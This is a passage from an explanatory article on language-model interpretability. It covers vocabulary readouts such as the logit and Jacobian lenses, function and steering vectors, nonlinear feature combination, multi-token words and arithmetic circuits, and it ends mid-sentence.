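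Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this for a broader property, the language of a text. They gave the model eight passages and four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether it switches language partway through. At the question's tokens, they swapped the J-lens vector of the passage's language with that of another language. The results for a Spanish passage and a swap with French were as follows.

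| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the explicit answers and the answers to questions that depended on them in essentially every trial, but had little effect on the other two tasks. The name of the language was among the top lens tokens about equally often in all four tasks. Here, unlike in the adjective example, the readout correctly shows a property the model has detected, but the model doesn't need its representation of that property to write the next sentence.

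The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still pick up Spanish spelling and grammar from the earlier words, which is probably how it continued the text. The same information was available when it named the language, but then the swapped vector determined the answer.

Anthropic says more generally that Claude doesn't rely on these J-lens components to use correct grammar. In the fourteen-task ablation, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether sentences were acceptable, but the ablation did not remove the vectors for the model's most likely next tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", those tokens would probably include *are* and *is*, so the ablation could remove a label such as *plural* without removing the preference for *are*.

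## Can a vector that makes the model perform a task be read as words?

Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually answer *slow*, even though the prompt never mentions opposites. In 2023, two groups found that models store much of what they infer from such examples in a single vector. Inserting this vector into a run without examples makes the model perform the task. The readouts of some of these vectors include the task's name or likely answers, but other vectors that work well yield only word fragments.

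### How function vectors are made

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts with worked examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average rise across all tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

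$$v_t = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top 10}} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

Adding this vector a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent when the prompt contained a query but no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the English–French vector added, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with *tous les jours*.

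Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, saved the complete residual stream activation at one layer, at the last arrow of a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". *Plum* is a dummy query, so the saved vector doesn't depend on the real question. They then ran the model on "Corn →" and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, this kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor the vector. In one test, the examples in the prompt showed past tenses but the vector came from a task with *-ing* forms, and the model gave the *-ing* form 95 per cent of the time.

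A vector that makes the model produce antonyms can't work by favouring one particular answer, because each word has a different antonym. It also can't be a fixed step between word vectors. If adding $v$ turned *hot* into *cold* and adding it again turned *cold* back into *hot*, $2v$ would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers between the point where the vector is added and the output carry out the task.

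Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the last country's capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples. The same method produced the antonym of the last word only 7 per cent of the time.

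### Task names, possible answers and fragments

Hendel and colleagues projected their vectors into the vocabulary and found some words that describe the task. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for translation from French include *English* and *equivalent*, and those for capital cities include *capital*, *cities* and *Paris*. The descriptive words never appeared in the prompts. But the translation list also contains *Mason*, *immer* and *Santi*, so a reader who didn't know the task might not guess it.

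The function vectors of Todd and colleagues mostly give possible answers, such as plural nouns for the singular–plural task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives this pattern from a simplified linear model. Suppose the residual stream keeps the inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ of the worked examples in separate dimensions. A task vector then has the form

$$v = \Big(\sum_i b_i x_i,\;\; \sum_i c_i y_i\Big),$$

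and the last layer makes its prediction from the second part. Projecting $v$ directly therefore gives a mixture of the example outputs. If real models work similarly, a list of capitals shows what kind of answer the examples had, but not the rule that connects a country to its capital. The same paper notes that the pattern is especially clear in GPT-J, so other models may give less readable lists.

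### A different vector with the same readout

Todd and colleagues tested whether the readout contains what makes a function vector work. They converted the vector's token scores into probabilities $Q$, then searched for a new vector whose readout matched them:

$$\hat v = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v))\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions agree. One version matched only the 100 most likely tokens and another matched all 50,000 or so. The matches were close in both versions. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy when the researchers added each vector to prompts without examples.

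| Task | Some top tokens of the function vector | Function vector | Match to top 100 | Match to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | *lesser*, *counterpart*, *wrong* | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | *Vanilla*, *Copy*, *Adapter* | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris* | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | *masc*, *embr* and broken characters | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
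| Present to past | *received*, *changed*, *killed* | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | *cards*, *stocks*, *helmets* | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

With the top 100 tokens matched, GPT-J's performance on four of the six tasks fell to about its level with no vector. A list of past-tense verbs correctly describes the answers, but a vector that produces the same list doesn't make the model put verbs into the past tense. The capitals task was the main exception, although the two figures for matched vectors vary by 15 to 19 percentage points between runs.

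The English–French vector has the least readable list, yet matching all of its token scores recovered 94 per cent of its accuracy. Its scores therefore preserve nearly all of the useful information, but that information can't be read from the top tokens.

For other tasks even the full match fell well short. The missing information may still be in the scores, because cross-entropy gives very unlikely tokens almost no weight, so two vectors can count as a close match even when those tokens' scores differ a lot. The final normalisation also removes the vector's length, which affects how strongly it steers the model.

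### Twelve tasks in six newer models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, April 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the broader claim that function vectors work in ways the logit lens can't detect. The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, translation into Spanish, past tenses and first letters, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

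Nadaf computed a vector for each template and layer by averaging the activation at the last token over 15 prompts with five worked examples each, then subtracting the average for the same 15 inputs without examples. Nadaf tested the vectors at different layers and strengths and reported the best accuracy. The vectors transferred well between templates. In the base version of Llama, antonym vectors reached 74 per cent accuracy both on their own template and on the other seven.

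A task counted as steerable in a model if accuracy with the vector exceeded 0.10. It counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the logit lens ranked the answer's first token in the top ten for more than 10 per cent of prompts. Nadaf expected to find tasks that were decodable but not steerable. Only 3 of the 72 task-model pairs were; 10 were steerable but not decodable, 58 were both and 1 was neither.

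The largest gap was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where steering had an accuracy of 0.96 and the lens scored 0.05. For capitals in the base Llama, steering had 0.88 and the lens 0.06. Both steering accuracies come from the best of eight templates, and the averages across templates are 0.78 and 0.67. For translation into Spanish in the base Mistral, the lens scored 1.00 and steering 0.92, which contradicts the preprint's statement that steering does at least as well as the lens for every task in every model.

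The vectors' own readouts were mostly unintelligible. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and translation into Spanish steered some models with over 0.90 accuracy, yet their top 50 tokens included fragments such as *deo*, *aber* and *aday*. On average, 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any of the task's questions. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than pointing towards answers.

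### What the lens was reading

The ten cases depend on logit-lens readings of activations without the vector. These readings show whether the model was already computing the answer, not whether the vector's effect is readable. The table gives the results for all ten, with accuracies averaged over templates. The last two columns give the results for a nonlinear probe (a small neural network that Nadaf trained to find answers the lens misses) and a control probe trained with the answers shuffled between inputs.

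| Task and model | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector | Lens without vector | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Llama base | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Category (such as *animal* for *dog*), Llama base | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
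| Capital, Mistral instruct | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| First letter, Llama base | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour, Llama base | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Colour, Gemma instruct | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Colour, Mistral instruct | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In seven of the ten cases, the model without the vector was right less than 10 per cent of the time. For capitals in the base Llama, the lens score peaks at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. Even there the score is low, so the model wasn't going to output the capital. It may not have computed the capital at all, in which case the lens could not have detected it.

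The other three cases all involve first letters, which accuracy and the lens score differently. Accuracy counts a letter that appears anywhere in the next three tokens, while the lens covers only the first of them. The lens is also scored on the letter without a leading space, but Llama and Mistral usually have a separate token for a word with the space in front. The lens could therefore miss a correct answer.

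Whether categories in the base Llama count as steerable depends on which accuracy is used. Nadaf defines steerability by average accuracy, which is 0.085 here, below the threshold. The counts, however, seem to use the best template, which reaches 0.40. Using the average would leave nine cases.

### Ten cases or fourteen

Nadaf also checked whether a version of the tuned lens could find the missing answers, and reports that 13 of 14 gaps remained. The four gaps beyond the earlier count of ten probably all come from one task, reversing the sentiment of a phrase. For the count of ten, Nadaf scored this task by whether the activation leans towards positive or negative words, which the lens can often detect. The count of 14 seems to require the answer's first token. Nadaf doesn't say why the counts differ, but the numbers for each model fit this explanation.

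The version Nadaf used can only rescale and shift each dimension separately, so it can't translate a concept that middle layers store along a different direction. It also read activations without the vector.

The nonlinear probe is more flexible, and Nadaf tested it on inputs it hadn't seen in training. To count as a success, it had to reach 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05. It succeeded in five of the ten cases, the first five in the table. The clearest case is first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the answer was present in a form that the unembedding couldn't decode.

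Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but three of them involve naming an object's colour. That task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without using the object's name. The control does this, so even a better probe could hardly score higher. The synonym result is also weak evidence, because the probe scored zero on past tenses in Gemma too, where the lens found 67 per cent or more of the answers. Most of those answers were probably absent from the probe's training data, and the same would apply to synonyms.

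### Readings of the vector and of its effects

The unreadable projections are better evidence for Nadaf's conclusion because they come from the vectors themselves. But the score counts only answers from the task's list of 60 to 95 pairs, so it would miss a word such as *capital* or a past-tense verb outside the list. The vectors also tend to work best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, and the Jacobian lens did not come out until three months later.

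One vector, for the first-letter task in the base Llama, was partly readable. About 82 per cent of its top tokens were single characters. Nadaf notes that these characters weren't the correct letters, but a single vector used for every word couldn't contain the correct letter for each.

Nadaf's vectors may also contain less information about the task than those of Todd and colleagues. Nadaf's templates already name the task, so the worked examples may mainly lead the model to give a short answer immediately. Adding one task's vector to another task's prompts would show how much of the effect is task-specific.

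Nadaf also applied the logit lens after adding the vector. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.92 for colours and by 0.61 for synonyms. Both are among the ten "not decodable" cases, but the answers can be read with the lens once the vector is added.

For capitals in the base Llama, the score stayed below 0.08 at every later layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma change attention or the activity of MLP neurons without writing answers into directions the unembedding can read. But the last layer's reading is the model's own prediction, so the lens would have to show the capital there if the steered model were about to write it. Accuracy counts a capital anywhere in the next five tokens, so the score could be low because the model writes something else before the capital.

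### Vectors that read as words

Some steering vectors do have readable projections. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of several models. The models often gave the right final answer without correcting the mistake in their reasoning. The researchers averaged the activations during these final answers and subtracted the corresponding average for runs with correct reasoning.

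In the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the top tokens of this "critique vector" include *Wait*, *however* and the Chinese for "but actually". In Qwen3-4B they include *wrongly* and *Nope*. On problems with an inserted mistake, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 per cent. The token lists may be readable largely because the vector directly affects the next token, since they come from late layers and contain words that a model often writes when it corrects itself.

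*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), also a single-author preprint, found that logit-lens readings can predict which vectors will work. The study used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, in five models. For each set, Billa made the vector by subtracting the average activation for prompts with one answer from the average for prompts with the other. The better the lens could read the answers without steering, the more the vector raised the probability of its target, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The score that a vector's own projection gave the target token also predicted this well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

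Billa's vectors push every prompt towards the same answer, whereas a function vector must produce a different answer for each input. Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary leaves out its indirect effect through later layers, and this omission matters much less when the vector promotes one answer than when it starts a computation. Consistent with this, the two kinds of vector work best at different layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa could redirect prompts about London to *Paris* at layer 22 of 26, but the same method had no effect in the middle of the network. Todd and colleagues' function vectors worked from the early-middle layers and lost most of their effect near the end.

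## What is lost when features combine across neurons and layers?

A function vector produces an answer only in combination with the rest of the prompt, such as the word whose antonym the model needs. Most features work in combination, but a vocabulary readout describes one vector at a time. When vectors add in the residual stream, their token scores add too, so the full scores of the separate vectors determine the combined scores, although the separate top tokens may give no hint of the result. Later layers are nonlinear, so even the full scores of two features can fail to predict their combined effect there.

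### Adding up unreadable lists

For an MLP block whose neurons have activations $s_j$ and output vectors $v_j$,

$$W_U \sum_j s_j v_j = \sum_j s_j\,(W_U v_j),$$

so the block's token scores are the weighted sum of its neurons' scores. A token can come first in the sum without being near the top for any neuron. Suppose 100 equally active neurons each score *violin* half a standard deviation above the average, and their scores for all other tokens are random and independent. In a vocabulary of 50,257, *violin* ranks about 15,500th in each list. Over 100 neurons its lead grows a hundredfold, but the random scores partly cancel, so their spread grows only tenfold. *Violin* ends up five standard deviations above the average, which almost always puts it first.

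Geva and colleagues ran WikiLM, the 16-layer model from their 2020 study, on 4,000 passages and compared the top token of each MLP block's output with the top tokens of all 4,096 neurons in the block. In every layer, the block's top token differed from every neuron's in at least about 68 per cent of passages. The figure for active neurons alone must be at least as high, because they are a subset of the block's neurons, 10 to 50 per cent of them on a typical passage. When a neuron did match, the token was a very common word, such as *the* or *of*, 60 per cent of the time.

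The top token of a block usually comes from many neurons together, but the combined output's top-token list isn't necessarily easier to read. In the 2022 annotation, readers connected fewer of the top tokens to a pattern for WikiLM's whole MLP outputs than for its single neurons.

An MLP block's output is added to the stream in the same way. When the block changed the stream's top token, the new top token was usually a "compromise" that neither the block nor the stream had ranked first. For example, if the stream scores three tokens at 5, 4 and 0, and the block adds 0, 4 and 5, the totals are 5, 8 and 5, so the second token ranks first. Geva and colleagues examined 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66 of them, the new token had little to do with the old one (*people* became *same*), and in the other 34 the two were related (*later* became *earlier*).

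### A neuron that computes AND

Nonlinear combination is harder to read. Suppose a residual stream has three entries, which the unembedding uses as the scores of *French*, *city* and *Paris*. One feature is active when the text is about France and writes (2, 0, 0). Another is active when the text asks for a capital and writes (0, 2, 0). A later neuron adds the first two entries, subtracts a threshold of 3, and outputs nothing if the result is negative:

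$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 3).$$

Its output vector is (0, 0, 5).

| Active features | Neuron's activation | *French* | *city* | *Paris* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Neither feature's token list gives *Paris* any score, and nor does the sum of the two lists. One can measure what the sum leaves out. If $g(x)$ stands for the final logits when the stream starts as $x$, the interaction between features $a$ and $b$ is

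$$I = g(a+b) - g(a) - g(b) + g(0).$$

Here it is 5 for *Paris* and zero for the other two tokens. If everything after the two features were linear, it would be zero for all three.

Projecting the neuron's output vector puts *Paris* first, which shows what the neuron promotes but not when it does so. Projecting its input vector, (1, 1, 0), would give *French* and *city*, but it would give the same two words for a neuron that needs only one of the features, because lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 turns AND into OR without changing either vector.

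The Jacobian lens recovers little of this interaction because a small change to the France feature affects *Paris* only in texts where the neuron is already active. If both features occur together in 1% of texts, the lens scores the France feature at 2 for *French* and 0.1 for *Paris*.

### Words made of several tokens

A similar problem arises whenever a word spans several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, and the word's meaning is not the sum of the pieces' meanings. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that this model assembles such words at their last token, mostly in its early and middle layers.

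The first experiment tested whether the model distinguishes real words from invented ones. The invented words were made by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real ones, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A simple classifier, which compares a vector with its four nearest neighbours, could hardly tell the two groups apart in the first few layers, but by layer 13 it was right 89 per cent of the time. It reached only 61 per cent when given the second-to-last token of longer words, so the difference depends on the word being complete.

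Kaplan and colleagues then tested which word the vector represents. They artificially split words that have their own token, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and checked whether the vector at *ts* was closest to the embedding of *cats*. They also introduced typos, which break a word into unusual pieces. This check is a logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding, because it looks for the word the model has just read and not the one that comes next. Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers inserted the vector into a new prompt for repeating a word twice and counted how often the model produced all the right tokens.

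| Word | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token, split artificially | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| One token, with a typo | About 40% | 66% |
| Several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored entry for the 22.6 per cent of multi-token words it never repeated. Or it may have entries for these words that this prompt does not bring out.

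The assembly has two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends to the piece before it more strongly than a single-token word attends to the previous word. This attention then falls by up to 90 per cent, and MLP blocks write the whole word into the residual stream. To test the second stage, the researchers split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing* and removed the MLP outputs whose readout named the whole word. This affected only about 5 per cent of layers, but recovery fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

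The model also needs these outputs to use the word. When Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked for their capitals, the model was right 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent when they removed the outputs whose readouts gave the country's name, and to 74 per cent when they removed random outputs. They could find the important outputs in a readout only because the test words had tokens of their own. *Northeastern* has no such token, so no single token in the readout would identify the corresponding output.

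Combining tokens into a word or name can also make the individual tokens harder to read. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as *Star Wars*. Projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary at that position may therefore reveal neither the individual tokens nor the full word or name.

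"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because Kaplan and colleagues' model could write out all the pieces of many words from a single vector taken from about the same depth. The vector evidently still identifies the word, and the model can retrieve its spelling later. The probes show that the pieces are no longer present in the form they had elsewhere.

Feucht and colleagues also used the drop in accuracy to search for sequences that the model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but they included fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the recovered sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases. The method finds examples of stored units but is far from finding them all.

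Near the output, the model has to turn a word back into tokens. Feucht and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on *st* and promotes *rag* as a step in producing *straggler*. Someone who read only the neuron's token list might think it relates to cloth. Lenses with directions for whole words can avoid part of this problem.

### Adding numbers

Most models have single tokens for small numbers, so a readout can show the answer to a sum. The steps before the answer are much less visible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the representation of a number $a$ as a line and four circles:

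$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\;\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\;\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\;\;\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

A fixed matrix maps these nine values into the residual stream. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share one point. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share another.

One test of the model of the representation took a number's activation from one sum, inserted it into another, and measured how much this raised the logit of the first sum's answer. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A reconstruction from the nine values raised it by 7.21, more than the 6.13 from the nine dimensions in which the activations vary most. But when the task was multiplying by 1.5, the reconstruction did worse than those nine dimensions (5.16 against 6.65), so the circles probably aren't the only way these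 models represent numbers.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, which is different from adding their vectors. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. In 27 + 35, the first number is at 252 degrees and the second at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn and 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. Adding the two vectors gives a direction of 216 degrees, which is the position of 6, halfway between 7 and 5. The correct rule multiplies coordinates:

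$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

So adding both numbers to the same residual stream can't compute their sum. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the total, and blocks from layer 19 onwards turn it into a score for the answer. The blocks in layers 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly indirectly, so projecting their outputs directly onto the vocabulary misses most of what they contribute. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two numbers, but they suspect a trigonometric identity like the one above.

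*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes individual neurons as a "bag of heuristics", each with a partial rule. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8, a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160, and each of the three adds one point. Then 158 scores 3 and no other number scores more than 2. None of the three neurons raises 158 more than the other numbers it favors, so the correct answer stands out only when their effects are added together.

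Nikankin and colleagues call neurons that promote possible answers direct heuristics. Other neurons, which they call indirect heuristics, respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, for example when it is even, and often write information for later layers instead. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The model often still got the answer right because other rules also supported it.

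The sum also helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, more of these neurons had rules that applied to a problem when the model got it wrong than when it got it right, but their combined contribution to the correct answer was somewhat smaller. The number of neurons whose lists contain the right answer would therefore be a poor predictor of whether the model will give it.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think they do, at least for addition. But the two accounts overlap. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a neuron that responds to even totals fits both a partial rule and a circle with a period of 2. Both used models that represent numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. Gemma-2-9B, which gives every digit its own token, must need extra steps to combine them.

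### Writes that later components cancel

A coherent list of top tokens can describe a vector correctly and still give the wrong idea of its effect if something else in the residual stream points the other way. Voita and colleagues found many neurons in the OPT models, including 5,351 in the largest, that fire for between one and five particular tokens, usually variants of the same word, whatever the context. These neurons' top tokens are plausible next words, but more than 80 per cent of the neurons also suppress the tokens that trigger them.

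Such a neuron might fire on *bank*, with *account* and *robbery* at the top of its token list and *bank* at the very bottom. Its output then promotes possible next tokens and subtracts some of what the embedding of *bank* put into the stream. A list of top tokens shows only the promotion. Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity in this way, whereas earlier work had assumed that later additions gradually obscure it.

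Attention heads can also erase what earlier heads wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced this in a four-layer model. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ at each later point with the ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 right after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the next layer. It then fell to 0.12 because six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed head 2's output from the input to these six heads, the ratio was still 0.91 at the same point. The six heads were therefore responding to what head 2 had written.

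Direct logit attribution, the usual estimate of a component's direct effect, assumes that the component's output stays in the residual stream to the end. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the estimate shows the first-layer head favouring *bottom* over *top*, and the model does predict *bottom*. But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text instead, the estimate stayed the same. The head's output favours *bottom* on any text, and the erasing heads usually remove most of that output. On ordinary text, they cancelled about 61 per cent of the head's apparent contribution to the choice between the two leading tokens.

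The residual stream may carry the head's output only long enough for the second layer to use it. A logit lens applied after the erasure would read both the original output and its negative, so it would avoid this error. The evidence covers one head in one very small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in larger models.

### When the intermediate answer appears

Some tasks have a natural intermediate result. To give the Spanish for the opposite of *bogus*, a model could first find *authentic* and then translate it as *auténtico*. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens to test when such results appear. They gave Llama 3 3B ten worked examples of each task, followed by a new question. They counted only questions where the model got each separate step and the combined answer right. This restriction matters because, even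 when the model could do both steps separately, it failed 20 to 100 per cent of the combined questions, depending on the task.

The measure was the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate result reached at any layer. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the result comes first in the list, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth. The antonym was clearly visible before the Spanish word, but when the model went from a film to the year its director was born, as from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the director didn't appear at any layer. Adding 10 and doubling gave a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling, even though the tasks are similar. In 82 per cent of examples, the measure was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either clearly visible or nearly absent.

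Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate result explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how often the model was right. The intermediate result was less visible in tasks where one fixed step in vector space, the same for every question, led more accurately from the input's embedding to the answer's row in the unembedding. This relationship explained 65 per cent of the variation in visibility. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model answers questions in those tasks directly, without working out the intermediate result. The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, three of which combine antonyms with translation, but four other models gave similar figures.

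The lens could also miss a director's name because the model represents the director in some other form. A full name usually takes several tokens, so the lens is less likely to show a director than an antonym. Khandelwal and Pavlick report that a second decoding method and interventions on the model supported their account, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Their prompts usually don't name the two steps, because doing so could lead the model to take them one at a time. Earlier studies that used questions such as "The mother of the singer of … is" may therefore have made intermediate results more likely to appear.

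### Which word goes with which

A list of tokens can include every relevant concept without showing how they relate. A list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight* fits a text about a spider with eight legs, but also one about eight spiders with injured legs. Nor does a list show the order of operations. One with *ten* and *double* at the top fits both adding ten to 699 and then doubling, which gives 1,418, and doubling 699 and then adding ten, which gives 1,408.

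To record such relations, a model needs some form of binding. Suppose a text describes a spider with eight legs and an ant with six, and the model simply adds the four words' vectors at one position. Then

$$v_{\text{spider}} + v_{\text{eight}} + v_{\text{ant}} + v_{\text{six}} = v_{\text{spider}} + v_{\text{six}} + v_{\text{ant}} + v_{\text{eight}},$$

so exchanging the two numbers would make no difference to the stream. A model can avoid this by leaving the facts at separate positions and using attention to find the right one. The binding dimensions that Lee, Belinkov and colleagues found in queries and keys seem to serve this purpose. To hold both facts at one position, the model needs directions that stand for pairs. A neuron that computes AND could write one when *spider* and *eight* belong together, but the vocabulary has no token for the pair.

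## What should one conclude from an incoherent token list?

An incoherent token list rules out little more than a strong direct push towards a small group of tokens that the reader would recognise as related. A neuron that writes a pair such as *spider* and *eight* may well have an unreadable list, but so may a vector for *Tuesday* in a layer where the model stores *Tuesday* differently from the unembedding, and a random direction usually does. Narrowing down the remaining possibilities takes further tests.

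### Six explanations and their tests

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The component is unused or noisy | Compare its token scores and its connections to later layers with those of random directions, then ablate it on varied text | It resembles a random direction, and removing it changes nothing |
| It has several unrelated roles | Sort the texts that activate it into groups | The groups have nothing in common, and ablation has a different effect on each |
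| The lens uses the wrong coordinates | Apply a corrected lens, such as the J-lens | The list becomes readable |
| The concept has no single-token name | Apply a lens with directions for whole words or phrases | One word or phrase stands out |
| The component acts through later ones | Ablate it with later components frozen, then free, and look for later queries, keys and neurons that respond to it | Most of the effect disappears when later components are frozen |
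| The reader missed the pattern | Show other readers the list with the activating texts | They find a pattern that predicts new activating texts |

A component that never activates on one dataset isn't necessarily unused, because it may activate on other texts. In some sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of features are "dead", meaning that they never activate on the dataset. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, sampled 1,850 dead features and tried 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9.1 per cent of the MLP features. In 73 per cent of these cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A lone token is an unusual text, so these features may still do nothing on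 ordinary writing.

Ablation is a better test than a token list of whether a component has a function. If removing the component never changes the output, the component probably has no function, unless another one takes over, as happened when researchers removed GPT-2's name mover heads.

If a component has several roles, its token list mixes them together. For example, a neuron that promotes three groups of 100 tokens each equally strongly will have about ten tokens from each group among its top 30, in mixed order. The texts that activate the component usually separate the roles more clearly if researchers also look at weaker activations, because the strongest may all come from one role.

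It is harder to distinguish wrong coordinates from an effect through later components, because later layers convert the vector in both cases. The J-lens can recover words that a component promotes in every text but not words that change from text to text. One way to measure the difference is to run the model on many texts with and without the component. If $\Delta(x)$ is the resulting change in the logits on text $x$, then

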